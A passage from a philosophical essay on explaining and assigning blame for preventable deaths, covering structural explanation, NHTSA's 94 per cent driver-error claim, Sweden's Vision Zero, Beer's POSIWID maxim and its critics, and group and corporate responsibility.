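Rose also showed that a large number of people at low risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Suppose a million ordinary drivers each have a one in 20,000 chance of killing someone in a given year, and 10,000 reckless drivers each have ten times that chance. The ordinary drivers will kill about 50 people and the reckless ones about five. Taking every reckless driver off the road would be worthwhile, but most of the deaths would still happen.

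Small numbers of deaths are harder to interpret. Daniel's firm had four deaths in six years. If similar firms with the same mileage and realistic schedules average 0.5 deaths in six years, the probability of four or more is about one in 570, assuming that the crashes are independent. If they average two, the probability is about one in seven, and the four deaths are weak evidence against the schedule. Even in the first case, the evidence is weaker if a journalist chose the firm because of its record, since about two in 1,000 such firms would have four or more deaths by chance alone.

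### Structural explanation

Philosophers have made a similar distinction about explanation in general. Alan Garfinkel, whose example of grading on a curve appeared earlier, argued that every question takes something for granted. He illustrated this with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, which Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* calls apocryphal. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is". The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton takes it for granted that he will rob something and explains why he chooses banks.

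"Why did he crash?" has the same ambiguity. It can mean "why did this driver crash here, when thousands of others did not?", and the answer may be that he was texting. It can also mean "why did a driver who was texting die here, when he would have survived on the next road?" Investigators who ask only the first question take the road for granted, so they will never find anything wrong with it, however many deaths they investigate.

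The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defend structural explanations with the idea of a program explanation. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, particular molecules break the glass, but if those molecules had missed, others would almost certainly have broken it. The temperature "programs for" the crack, meaning that it makes a crack very likely, whichever molecules cause it. In the same way, the eight-hour schedule makes it likely that one of the firm's drivers will fall asleep, without determining which driver or which night.

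Haslanger makes a related point with a dog treat inside a ball. She throws the ball and it rolls into a gully. The fact that the treat was in the ball explains why it ended up in the gully better than its exact path does, because that explanation would still hold if she had thrown the ball a little higher or the wind had been stronger.

Individualists object that structures can affect what happens only through people. A schedule, for example, can cause a crash only by affecting what someone does, such as how a driver drives a lorry. They say that if we knew what every driver and manager believed, wanted and did, we would have explained every death, and "the structure" would be a short name for those facts.

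Jackson and Pettit can accept that the temperature has no effect beyond that of the molecules. They reply that a complete account of what the molecules did would still omit a fact worth knowing, that the flask would have cracked even if the molecules had moved differently. Haslanger adds that structures limit what people can do as well as what they think. She cannot cook idli, a South Indian steamed cake, without an idli steamer, whatever she believes about steamers. The objection is even weaker for roads, because a roadside tree can kill people without influencing their beliefs.

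It is less clear which structures explain an outcome. In *What is social structural explanation?* (2023), Ross discusses Jason, who loses his factory job because the city cancels the only bus that could get him there by six in the morning. Haslanger would explain this by Jason's place in a larger whole. Ross replies that Jason is also part of a family and a church, and neither explains why he lost his job. Her simpler test is whether changing the structure would have changed the outcome. Jason would have kept his job if the bus had been running. If it had been running and he had chosen not to catch it, his choice would explain the loss.

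Ross regards structure and choice as interacting causes. Like the battery and the switch in a torch, neither does anything without the other. Structure has a special role because it determines the available options and is usually harder for the person to change. Ross's account is the most useful of these for studying deaths because Ross states what evidence would count against a structural explanation. The explanation is wrong if the structure changes, everything else stays the same and just as many people die.

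### The claim that drivers cause 94 per cent of crashes

American officials, journalists and developers of self-driving cars have often claimed that drivers cause 94 per cent of crashes. The number comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. From July 2005 to December 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, a sample weighted to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. NHTSA said one aim was to help develop technology to avoid crashes, so it made sense for the survey to concentrate on the final seconds before each crash.

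NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) reports that investigators normally chose a single "critical reason" for each crash. This was the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact, and "often the last failure in the causal chain". They assigned it to the driver in 94 per cent of crashes, the vehicle in 2 per cent and the environment in 2 per cent. It was unknown in the other 2 per cent.

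These shares add up to 100 per cent because each crash got only one critical reason. On the imaginary road above, investigators using this method would probably attribute the six shared deaths to distracted drivers, since the distraction came last. Each mistake they recorded would be real, but someone who read their report as a list of causes would not learn that a better design would have prevented all six deaths.

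The method also makes it almost impossible for road design to be a critical reason, because the design is in place for years before the crash. The investigators chose it in about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes, or one in 2,000. They chose "recognition errors", such as inattention, in 41 per cent of the crashes they assigned to drivers, and "decision errors" in 33 per cent. Decision errors included driving too fast for a curve, but an engineer might describe the same problem as a curve too sharp for the road's usual speed. Another category, in which sleep was the most common reason, made up 7 per cent. Under this system, the critical reason for Daniel's crash would be that he fell asleep, whatever his schedule was.

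The investigators also did not inspect the vehicles in detail, so they mostly recorded faults that they could see from outside, such as worn tyres. The survey was about crashes, most of which do not kill anyone. Whether people survive depends heavily on speed, the strength of the car and what it hits, and the critical reason for a crash does not measure any of these.

NHTSA warned that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault. Many people ignored this warning. Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Survey* (2019), a column in a local newspaper, had a headline saying that drivers were "at fault in 94% of crashes". A resident of Maine, arguing that vehicle inspections do not make roads safer, told the state's legislature that drivers cause 94 per cent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 per cent. The copy of NHTSA's summary filed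 with his testimony includes the warning.

The claim was also older than the survey. Visual Expert, a website about human error in accidents, traces a similar figure to a 1979 study that found driver error contributed to 92.6 per cent of accidents. "Contributed to" is a more careful wording because it leaves room for other causes.

In 2020, the Vision Zero Network, an American campaign group, began asking public agencies to stop using the 94 per cent figure. Its director, Leah Shahum, said in Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) that the "myth" was stopping communities from adopting better policies and road designs. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, also criticised the figure, and the Department of Transportation removed it from its website in early 2022.

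The survey is still good evidence that drivers make mistakes before nearly all crashes. A technology that prevented those mistakes without adding new ones could prevent most crashes. But we cannot infer from this how many deaths a better road would prevent, and it could also prevent most of them.

### Sweden's Vision Zero

In 1997, the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy with the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. Its designers assumed that people will always make mistakes, so they tried to make those mistakes survivable as well as less common.

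Under the policy, road users must follow the rules, and the people who design and run the system, including road authorities and vehicle makers, are responsible for how safe it is overall. If road users break the rules because they do not know them, do not accept them or cannot follow them, the designers must take further measures. The designers' responsibility is forward-looking. Swedish police still arrest drunk drivers. When a drunk driver kills someone, an engineer is not automatically to blame, but the road authority has to ask what would have prevented the death.

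The designers based maximum speeds on what a human body can survive. Where cars and pedestrians mix, cars should travel at no more than about 30 kilometres an hour. Where cars can hit each other from the side, the maximum should be about 50, and where they can collide head-on, about 70. Higher speeds are acceptable only on roads that prevent these kinds of collision. Small differences in speed matter because the energy of a moving car increases with the square of its speed. A car travelling at 50 has 2.8 times as much energy as the same car at 30.

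The best-known measure is the "2+1" road. Sweden had many wide rural roads with one lane in each direction, where drivers often drifted or overtook into oncoming traffic. Engineers repainted them with three lanes, gave the middle lane to each direction in turn so drivers could overtake, and put a steel-cable barrier between opposing traffic. Sweden also built roundabouts, lowered speed limits and installed speed cameras.

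Many countries now use a broader version, usually called the Safe System approach. It treats roads, speeds, vehicles, road users and emergency care as layers of protection, so that when one fails another may still save someone. The US Department of Transportation adopted it in 2022. The approach also includes policies aimed at individual behaviour, such as seat-belt laws.

### Did Vision Zero reduce deaths?

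Road deaths in Sweden fell by about 60 per cent, from 541 in 1997 to 266 in 2010 and about 210 in 2024, but Vision Zero did not cause all of this fall. Deaths had already fallen by more than half between their peak in the 1960s and 1997. They rose to 591 in 2000, before most of the new measures were in place. Cars also became much safer, and the recession after 2008 reduced traffic.

Britain is a useful baseline because its roads were about as safe as Sweden's and it had no national Vision Zero policy. Road deaths in Britain fell from 3,599 in 1997 to 1,850 in 2010, a drop of 49 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in Sweden. This suggests that adopting the goal made little difference by itself. It does not show that the measures were useless, because Britain was using many of the same ones under other names, including speed cameras and safer junctions.

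The evidence for particular measures is stronger. Swedish evaluations found that deaths fell by roughly three quarters on roads converted to 2+1 with cable barriers. Part of that may be regression to the mean, since some of those roads would have improved anyway if engineers started with the ones that had the most recent deaths. But the fall is large, and the mechanism is easy to understand. Drivers still drifted out of their lanes, which an investigator would have called the critical reason for a crash. They often hit the cables, but the cables kept them from hitting oncoming lorries.

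The United States had about 39,000 road deaths in 2024, and early federal estimates for 2025 point to a further fall of six or seven per cent. The 2024 rate was 11 to 12 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with about two in Sweden. Americans drive more, which explains some of the gap, but their death rate per kilometre driven is still roughly three times Sweden's. Rose's distinction applies here. Nearly every American crash may involve a driver's mistake, but that cannot explain the gap unless American drivers make far more mistakes than Swedish ones or their mistakes are more often fatal. Road design, speed, bigger vehicles, drink-driving and lower seat-belt use affect how many mistakes drivers make and how often those mistakes are fatal.

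### Places where deaths did not fall

Los Angeles adopted Vision Zero in 2015 and aimed to eliminate traffic deaths by 2025. It had 186 deaths in 2015 and more than 300 in 2022. Between those years, deaths rose by about a fifth across the United States but by more than half in Los Angeles. San Francisco, which adopted the policy in 2014, had 31 deaths that year and more than 40 in 2024. In New York, deaths fell at first, from about 300 in 2013 to about 200 in 2018, then rose above 270 in 2021.

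Sweden has also had trouble reducing road deaths. They rose from 266 in 2010 to 324 in 2018, and the current target is no more than 133 by 2030.

Supporters of Vision Zero often say that the American cities never really tried it. This is partly true. In 2017, for instance, Los Angeles removed traffic lanes from several streets in the Playa del Rey area to slow cars, then restored them within months after drivers protested. But if supporters explain every failure this way, no result could count as evidence against the policy.

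A fairer test of Vision Zero is to check what each city built, rather than whether it adopted the name, and compare those streets with similar streets it left alone. The test should also account for political resistance. If residents reliably force cities to remove safer designs, those designs may prevent few deaths even if they work wherever they remain. A claim that Vision Zero would have saved 100 people in Los Angeles holds only if the city could have kept the lanes closed.

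## Judging what a system is for by what it produces

After Los Angeles restored the traffic lanes in Playa del Rey, a critic could have said that the city's streets are for moving cars quickly, and that the goal of zero deaths was only talk. People often reason this way about institutions that keep producing deaths. The usual slogan is "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID), which the British management consultant Stafford Beer coined. Speakers can use it as sensible advice about studying organisations or as an accusation of mass murder.

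### Beer's maxim in management

Beer worked in management cybernetics, which applies ideas about control and feedback to organisations. Managers would tell him what their systems were for, but he thought it more useful to watch what the systems did. He said there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose was something it constantly failed to do. In a 2001 lecture, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he called the maxim a better starting point than attributions of good intention or moral judgement, although people now use it to make moral judgements.

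Quality Digest, a trade magazine, quotes Beer's view that "a good observer will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". Different observers may assign different purposes to the same system. Beer's car once needed spare parts, and the manufacturer moved them between garages so slowly that other things broke before the first repair was finished. The company may have seen this as a system for tying up as little money as possible in parts, but Beer saw it as a system for not supplying them. He also decided that the purpose of the railway near his home in Wales was to discourage him from travelling by train. He knew that such conclusions could sound absurd, and used them to show that a system's purpose depends on the observer.

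In a 1994 seminar recorded in *The Falcondale Collection*, Beer argued that market research is for cutting information down, since it lets a firm ignore most of the public and concentrate on a few likely customers. This can be true even if the firm sincerely believes, as most people do, that market research is for gathering knowledge.

The American environmental scientist Donella Meadows took a similar view in *Thinking in Systems*. If a frog turns right and catches a fly, then turns left and catches another, we infer that its purpose is to catch flies. If a government says it cares about the environment but spends little money or effort on protecting it, environmental protection is not its purpose.

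Neither example depends on success. A frog that missed half its flies would still be trying to catch flies, because it turns towards them wherever they are. The government's low spending counts against it in a way that dirty rivers alone would not. So "what it does" can refer to a system's results or to the efforts people make within it, and these differ whenever a task is hard.

Meadows also thought that a system could have a purpose that nobody in it had. Her example is a society full of drug addiction, which no one wants but several groups together keep going. Users want relief from pain, dealers want money, governments ban the drugs, and people who are not addicted care more about protecting themselves than about helping addicts recover.

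### Four claims under one slogan

The blogger nelhage suggests that people who argue about POSIWID often talk past each other, because some are giving technical advice and others are assigning blame. An engineer might use it as a reminder to check whether a program actually records a message or is only supposed to. At least four claims go under the slogan, and Daniel's haulage firm can illustrate them:

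- Study results before intentions. To understand the firm, look at when its drivers rest, not at its safety policy.
- A persistent failure may hide another aim. If the firm has promised for six years to reduce fatigue and nothing has changed, perhaps cheap delivery matters more to it.
- People who know about a side effect and keep the arrangement accept the side effect. If managers know that the schedule exhausts drivers and still keep it, they have accepted exhausted drivers.
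- Every regular result is intended. The firm wants people to die.

If every regular result were intended, the claims about hidden aims and acceptance would follow, and results would be an excellent guide to intentions. But none of these points implies that every regular result is intended. Studying results first does not require a view about motives. If it reveals a persistent failure, that is a reason to look for a hidden aim, but the failure may instead be due to incompetence, lack of money or a hard problem. A list of results also cannot show whether people accepted them, because that depends on whether they knew and could have done otherwise. And people can accept a result without intending it, as a patient accepts the pain of having a tooth drilled.

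### Scott Alexander's objections

In 2025, the American blogger Scott Alexander argued that the maxim is obviously false. Taken literally, it implies that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, and that the purpose of the Ukrainian army is to get stuck in a years-long stalemate. The hospital tries to cure as many patients as possible, but cancer is hard to cure. The Ukrainian army is trying to win, but so is the Russian army. By the same reasoning, one purpose of the British government would be to propose a controversial sentencing policy, defend it for a while and then drop it, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide.

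Alexander answered his critics in a second post, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025). His best new argument is that knowing what an organisation is trying to do helps us predict its actions, even when it fails. Iran's intelligence service has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. If we assume that it is trying to keep them out, we can predict that it will question security staff and try to intercept Israeli messages. Without that assumption, we would have no reason to expect these actions rather than any others.

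This works against people who infer purpose from results. It works less well against Meadows, who could watch the agency question its staff and infer the same aim without reading its mission statement. But often we cannot infer an aim from behaviour alone. President Biden's ban on exporting advanced chips to China was consistent with wanting to slow Chinese AI and with wanting to keep Chinese people from playing video games. We know which aim he had partly because of what officials said and who lobbied them. Stated aims are evidence too, though people sometimes lie about them.

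He also objects that people infer a system's purpose from whichever of its many effects they hate most. One critic of American criminal justice points to the number of black people in prison and concludes that the system exists to oppress them, while another points to criminals who get light sentences and concludes that it exists to get people raped and murdered.

People can also attribute a result to the wrong system. Suppose a country's housing agency makes homes slightly cheaper than they would otherwise be, while planning rules and investors push prices up. Rising prices would not show that the agency's purpose is to make homes expensive. The same baseline problem applies to deaths, since a clinic in a poor district may have a high death rate and still save many people.

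Alexander agrees that when a system keeps failing and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it serves some other aim. He thinks people should say that instead of the slogan, which implies that no other explanation is possible. He also thinks the slogan pushes people from the balanced view that systems fail for many reasons to the paranoid view that whoever is in charge wants them to fail.

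### What defenders reply

Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*, points out that the hospital and the army face hard problems, whereas other systems get bad results because of how they reward people. If the leaders of a civil service say they want rapid innovation but the service rewards caution, it will be slow, and changing what it rewards could make it faster. Reddy thinks it is reasonable to infer a system's purpose from its results in such cases.

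Alexander replies that we can already say this in ordinary words: the goal is rapid change, but perverse incentives prevent it. He uses "purpose" and "goal" to mean the same thing. Reddy disagrees, because goals belong to people, and the people in a large organisation have many different ones. Its founders may have wanted one thing and its present leaders another, while the staff mostly want promotion. It is unclear whose goal counts as the organisation's purpose, except where one person has unusual control, as in a small company or a dictatorship. Reddy would therefore look at what a system reliably produces and what role it plays in the larger systems around it, just as we can say that a bird's wings are for flying although nobody designed them.

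Much of this is a dispute about the word "purpose", but the word matters when people have died. If a system can have a purpose that no person ever had, its purpose can be lethal without anybody having wanted the deaths, though most listeners will assume that somebody did.

Rob, a commenter quoted by Alexander, draws on Beer's experience as a consultant to defend the slogan. He argues that managers can protect a failing system for years by restating what it is meant to achieve. This often works because people are bad at separating intentions from outcomes. Rob sees the slogan as a useful answer to such managers. Alexander believes hardly anyone still thinks institutions always pursue their stated aims, but if Rob is right, plenty of people still act as if they did.

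Rob also argues that continuing a system with known outcomes means tacitly accepting those outcomes as its real purpose, but this goes too far. The patient in the dentist's chair would choose painless drilling if it cost the same, so the pain was never the purpose. Meadows quotes the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who complained that "side-effects" is a name for effects people did not foresee or do not want to think about. He was right that a side effect can be as important as the main effect, for example when people die from it. But we still need a way to distinguish what people are trying to bring about from what they put up with.

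### Theories of function

Sociologists and philosophers have long debated when an effect counts as a function. In *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton warned against confusing people's motives with the consequences of what they do. A practice has a manifest function if it helps a group in a way that people intended, and a latent function if it helps in a way that nobody intended or recognised. For example, Hopi rain ceremonies bring scattered members of the group together and may strengthen their sense of belonging, even though they do not produce rain.

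Merton thought the idea would stop observers from dismissing a practice as inertia or "manipulation by powerful subgroups in the society" when the practice fails at its stated aim. These two explanations correspond roughly to the lazy and the paranoid uses of POSIWID. We also have to say whom a function serves, since an institution can help some groups and harm others, as Muller notes in *A Mertonian Toolkit*. For example, docking the pay of late drivers may benefit the supermarket but harm the drivers.

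But finding a benefit does not explain why a practice exists. The Hopi may hold the ceremony only because they want rain, even if it also unites them. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. *Functions* (1993), by Godfrey-Smith, credits him with redirecting the whole debate. The handbook chapter *Function and Teleology* illustrates the idea with the heart, which pumps blood and makes a throbbing sound. Animals have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive, so pumping is the function and the sound is a by-product. Similarly, the function of windscreen wipers is to remove water because that is why manufacturers fit them.

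On Wright's account, the haulage firm's schedule is for cheap delivery if that is why the firm keeps it. The deaths happen regularly but do not explain why the schedule exists, just as the heart's sound does not explain why the heart exists.

The philosopher Christopher Boorse described a problem case for Wright. A scientist notices a leak in a hose carrying chlorine, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak persists because it releases gas, yet releasing gas is surely not its function. Something similar can happen in institutions. Understaffing on a hospital ward may leave nurses too exhausted to complain, which helps the understaffing continue even if nobody planned it.

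In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins rejected the assumption that a function has to explain why something is there, which he said had never been properly defended. On his account, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole that we want to explain. The heart functions as a pump when we are explaining how blood circulates. This is close to Beer's view, because the observer chooses what to explain. The pay penalty has a role in explaining how the firm delivers so cheaply and also in explaining how it produces crashes, but neither explanation shows why the penalty exists. Cummins's approach is therefore good for tracing how an institution causes deaths, but it cannot support an accusation about what the institution is for.

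The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster objected that social scientists often notice that an arrangement benefits some group and conclude that the benefit explains the arrangement. He argued that they also need to show a feedback mechanism by which the benefit keeps the arrangement going. Natural selection is that mechanism in biology, but researchers studying society have to find one for each case.

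Competition could give a system a purpose that nobody chose. Suppose haulage firms set their schedules by guesswork. The firms with the tightest schedules charge the least, win the most contracts and grow, while the more cautious ones close. After ten years, most lorries run on tight schedules, even if no manager ever compared speed with safety. The essay *POSIWID* goes further and claims that any system under this kind of selection has survival as its purpose. Even if that is right, the firms' survival does not depend on the deaths. Tight schedules spread because they lower prices, and the deaths probably slow that spread slightly by raising insurance costs.

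Identifying an incentive does not by itself explain how it produces an outcome either. Some people argue that agencies come to prolong the problems they exist to solve, because they would close if the problems went away. Alexander responds by asking whether abolishing the fire brigade would lead to fewer fires.

### A test for purpose

These theories suggest five questions to ask about a harmful result:

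1. Is it regular? A single disaster is weak evidence of what a system is for.
2. Is it known? Somebody with authority over the arrangement must be aware of the result, or have good reason to be.
3. Has anyone refused a feasible alternative? If nothing better was available, keeping the arrangement tells us little.
4. Does the result help to keep the system going? There should be an identifiable mechanism, such as money, votes or contracts, and it should run through the harm itself.
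5. Does the system resist correction? When something reduces the harm, do people or pressures within the system bring it back?

If the answer to the second and third questions is yes, people have accepted the result. To call it a purpose, we also need a yes to the last two, and even that may not be enough, because Boorse's leak and the exhausted nurses could pass. Suppose someone offers the haulage firm a device that stops drowsy drivers from crashing, costs nothing and delays no deliveries. Managers who merely tolerated the crashes would take it. If they refused it because they wanted the crashes to continue, we could call the crashes an aim.

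A siege meets the test. If food reaches the surrounded town by river, the army blocks the river, and if people then dig a tunnel, it blocks the tunnel. Like Meadows's frog, the soldiers change what they do to keep getting the same result, which here is hunger. The commanders need the hunger to make the town surrender, so they would refuse even a free remedy for it. Starving the town is part of their plan, even if they say they regret it.

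### The hospital and the mine

Suppose a cancer hospital treats 1,000 patients a year and 333 of them die. The deaths are regular and the staff know about them, but if no better treatment is available, nobody has refused an alternative. The hospital depends on people getting cancer but not on their dying of it, since it would attract more patients if it cured more of them. When a better drug appears, the doctors use it. Alexander is therefore right that the deaths are not this hospital's purpose.

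Now suppose a second hospital with similar patients loses only 300 in every 1,000 because it starts treatment two weeks sooner. The first hospital's board has known this for five years and could afford to do the same, but has spent the money on a new entrance hall. About 33 people who could have lived have died each year. The first hospital is still for curing cancer, and the extra deaths serve no aim, but the board has accepted them. The difficulty of curing cancer explains 300 of the deaths each year but does not excuse the other 33.

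Beer himself gave a real example of a lethal institution in *The Culpabliss Error* (1996), a lecture for his seventieth birthday: a Canadian mine that had exploded, killing twenty people. The managers said they did not know that they had received a report declaring the mine unsafe. Safety inspectors had confirmed the danger but did not think it was their job to check whether anyone had acted. Beer did not name the mine, but his description resembles the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia, where an explosion killed 26 miners in May 1992.

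At Westray, methane caught fire and set off an explosion of coal dust. Mining engineers had known for decades how to prevent such explosions, by ventilating the tunnels, clearing up the dust and covering what remains with powdered limestone. Ten days before the explosion, inspectors ordered the company to deal with the dust. A public inquiry later found that managers had put production ahead of safety. The company also paid miners bonuses based on output.

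The dust was a regular result, but the deaths were not, because the explosion happened only once. The managers knew about the dust and had a feasible way to remove it. Leaving it there helped to maintain coal production, at least for a while, because spreading limestone took miners away from digging. The managers also resisted correction, and the inquiry heard that they had intimidated miners who complained. The deaths helped nobody. The mine never reopened, and the company that owned it collapsed the following year.

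The purpose of the Westray mine was to produce coal, and neglecting the coal dust served that purpose. A manager could truthfully deny that the purpose was to kill miners, but would still have to explain why the dust was neglected.

### Blame without a purpose

A person can have the control and knowledge that blame requires without wanting anyone to die. Daniel did not want to hit the parked car. Likewise, people who run an institution can be to blame for keeping an arrangement that kills people, even if they gain nothing from the deaths. Friedrich Engels's charge of "social murder" also depends on what a society knows, not on whether it intends to kill.

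Beer invented the word "culpabliss" for culpable ignorance of consequences. In one of his examples, a judge sends a young man to prison for a minor offence, and other prisoners rape him there. Beer claimed that everyone who works with prisons knows this will happen. There would be an outcry if a judge openly sentenced someone to three months of daily rape, but an ordinary prison sentence can have the same result without anyone mentioning it. Rape is not certain in every such case, but the judge would have a duty to consider even a serious risk of it. That risk is relevant to whether the sentence is right, even though rape is not the sentence's purpose.

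The same reasoning applies to the mine managers' claim that they did not know about the report. If they failed to read their post, or made it clear that bad news was unwelcome, their ignorance is their own fault, like that of the planner who leaves the drivers' complaints unopened. Responsibility is harder to assign if several managers each knew part of the danger and nobody put the parts together. It depends partly on whether a company can be a group agent, with knowledge and responsibility of its own.

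Beer believed that the law was badly equipped for such cases because it requires a guilty mind, and that British law had required direct intention since 1957. He exaggerated, because a jury in England can find that a defendant intended a death if the defendant knew it was a virtually certain result of their actions. Manslaughter by gross negligence also requires no intention to harm.

Knowingly accepting deaths is not always wrong. Suppose a vaccination programme saves 10,000 people a year and kills ten through allergic reactions. The officials who run it are not to blame for continuing if no safer vaccine exists. But if they ignore a new vaccine that is equally effective, has the same price and doesn't cause these reactions, they are to blame for the ten deaths a year that follow, even though the programme's purpose has not changed. Most real cases are harder because the safer alternative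 costs more, and people can reasonably disagree about how much is worth paying.

Critics who insist that an institution wants people to die are trying to prove more than they need to. Its managers can respond by showing that they did not want the deaths, which is usually true. They would find it much harder to answer the charge that they knew about the deaths, could have prevented them at a reasonable cost and chose not to.

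## Dividing responsibility between organisations and their members

If the mine managers in Beer's lecture really did not know about the safety report, the company had the warning on file but nobody was aware of it. Some philosophers would say that the company still knew about the danger, because an organisation can have knowledge of its own, and was to blame for doing nothing. Others would say that only people know things, and that blaming a company is a loose way of blaming whoever runs it.

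### What makes an organisation an agent

A group agent is an organisation that forms and acts on its own judgements, which may differ from those of its members. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known account. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) defines an agent as something that has beliefs and goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals according to its beliefs. Even a thermostat arguably qualifies, since it registers the temperature, has a target and turns the heating on or off. Daniel's haulage firm also qualifies, because it records how long deliveries take, aims to deliver cheaply and raises its prices when fuel costs more.

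Responsibility must require more than a thermostat's capacities, since nobody blames a thermostat. List adds that the agent must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on those judgements. Like a person, it must also control what it chooses, and have the relevant information or "reasonable access" to it. The reference to access matters for the mine, because a company has reasonable access to a report in its own filing cabinet.

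Many groups fail these conditions. List imagines pedestrians in a town centre whose movements happen to produce a stampede. They have no shared goal and no way of making a decision, so there is no group to blame. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton took a similar view of groups in general, arguing that when people say the working class is determined to resist a law, they mean that most workers are. List accepts this for the working class but not for firms, courts or governments, which have procedures for reaching decisions. For Pettit (2023), group agency also involves a voice that the members authorise and the ability to make commitments. A firm can promise to recall a dangerous product, and its customers can hold the firm to that promise even if every manager who made the promise has left.

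### A vote on a safety device

If Quinton were right, we could always discover what a group thinks by asking its members. Pettit has an example in which this fails. The workers who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that would protect them from electrocution. They agree that they should buy it if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay, but not otherwise. Three of them vote as follows:

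| | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Is the loss bearable? | Buy the device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker is consistent, but the majority is not. It accepts all three reasons for buying the device and unanimously rejects the device.

The company can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the three reasons and drawing the conclusion from them. It then buys the device even though every owner judges that it should not, which is why Pettit says that the judgement belongs to the company. Alternatively, it can vote only on the purchase and keep no official view about the reasons. This is simpler, but makes it hard for the company to explain its decisions or learn from them.

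All that happened here is that three people voted under a rule, and List and Pettit do not believe that a company exists independently of its members. But the same three people with the same opinions would have made a different decision under a different rule. To explain why the company has no safety device, we need to know how it makes decisions as well as what its members think.

Now suppose that the workers vote only on the purchase, and a few months later a fourth worker is electrocuted. Anna can say that she honestly doubted the device would work, Ben that he thought the risk was tiny, and Carla that she could not have paid her rent. Perhaps each had good grounds and none is to blame, even though between them they had accepted every reason for buying the device.

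### The objection that only people have minds

Even if organisations make judgements, it may seem odd to blame them. When someone blames a driver for killing her sister, she wants him to understand what he did and feel guilty about it. A haulage firm cannot feel anything, even if it publishes an apology that its lawyers have approved.

Björnsson and Hess (2017) offer the most direct reply in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*. They imagine Acme, a chemicals manufacturer committed to making a profit and protecting the environment. Its staff may not care about either goal, but they follow its policies at work, and Acme changes its plans when circumstances change. Its commitments therefore function like a person's beliefs and desires. Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can have an equivalent of guilt in the same way. For example, after a death it might acknowledge its fault, compensate the family,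 change its procedures and give more weight to safety from then on, even if doing so cost it money.

This defence assumes that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in guiding behaviour. Björnsson and Hess admit that some readers will take their conclusion as a reason to reject that assumption. LeBar (2019) stresses how much they have to prove, since the organisation itself must have these capacities, and guilt among the people who work there is not enough.

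Shoemaker (2019) offers a compromise. Companies seem blameworthy but not suitable targets for angry blame, which is a paradox only if there is a single kind of responsibility. If there are several, a company might qualify for some and not others. That seems right for preventable deaths, since a firm that can understand a safety report and act on it can be at fault for ignoring it, whether or not it makes sense to be angry with the firm.

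Pettit also gives a practical argument for holding organisations responsible. If only individuals could be responsible, people would have an incentive to arrange their affairs so that the organisation did the harm and no individual was much to blame. Holding the organisation responsible gives its members a reason to build procedures for noticing warnings.

### The problem of many hands

Blaming an organisation does not settle what its members deserve. In 1980, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results.

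Thompson thought we should ask what each official contributed, what they knew and what they could have done. He rejected two popular alternatives. One is to blame whoever is at the top, but when a minister resigns over a mistake she could not have known about, the resignation is a ritual, and the officials who made the mistake may keep their jobs. The other is to blame everybody in the organisation, which treats the person who objected like the person who signed the order. He also rejected some common excuses, such as "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because an official who says this has still done it.

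This work is slow but often succeeds. At Daniel's firm, it would distinguish the planner who wrote the schedule from the manager who saw the complaints and the accountant who only processed the pay deductions. But investigators may examine everyone and still find too little blame to match the harm, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

To justify blaming an organisation, we have to show that it meets the conditions for responsibility. List warns against inferring that organisations must be responsible just because holding only individuals responsible would leave gaps, and gaps are bad. This doesn't follow, because morality may contain gaps. Nobody did anything wrong in the stampede, and we should not invent a culprit because people got hurt.

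The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees doubt that gaps are as common as Pettit's example suggests. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act was one of its causes under the NESS test and they had a reasonable opportunity to act in a way that was less likely to contribute. Two votes were enough to reject the safety device. Anna's vote and Ben's together form a sufficient set, and so does any other pair, so all three workers were causes of the decision. Each could also have voted the other way. On this account there are three responsible people and no gap. (In later work, Braham and van Hees consider a different difficulty, in which somebody is responsible for each feature of an outcome but nobody is responsible for all of it.)

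Pettit could accept all of this and still say there is a gap in blame, because someone who votes reasonably on the evidence has an excuse. The dispute then depends on how much evidence we expect members to seek. If Anna had asked her colleagues about the device, she would have learned that they both thought it worked. In most real organisations, somebody has the job of putting such information together. If that person fails to do it, there is no gap, because they are to blame. If nobody has the job, those who set up the organisation, or who have run it since, usually bear some blame. Complete gaps are therefore probably rare, but there may often be less individual blame than people expect from the number of deaths.

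### Measuring a person's share

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a numerical measure of how much one person contributed to a joint result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the thought that a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 victory. They define a person's degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person's act decisive. Someone whose act was not a cause at all scores 0.

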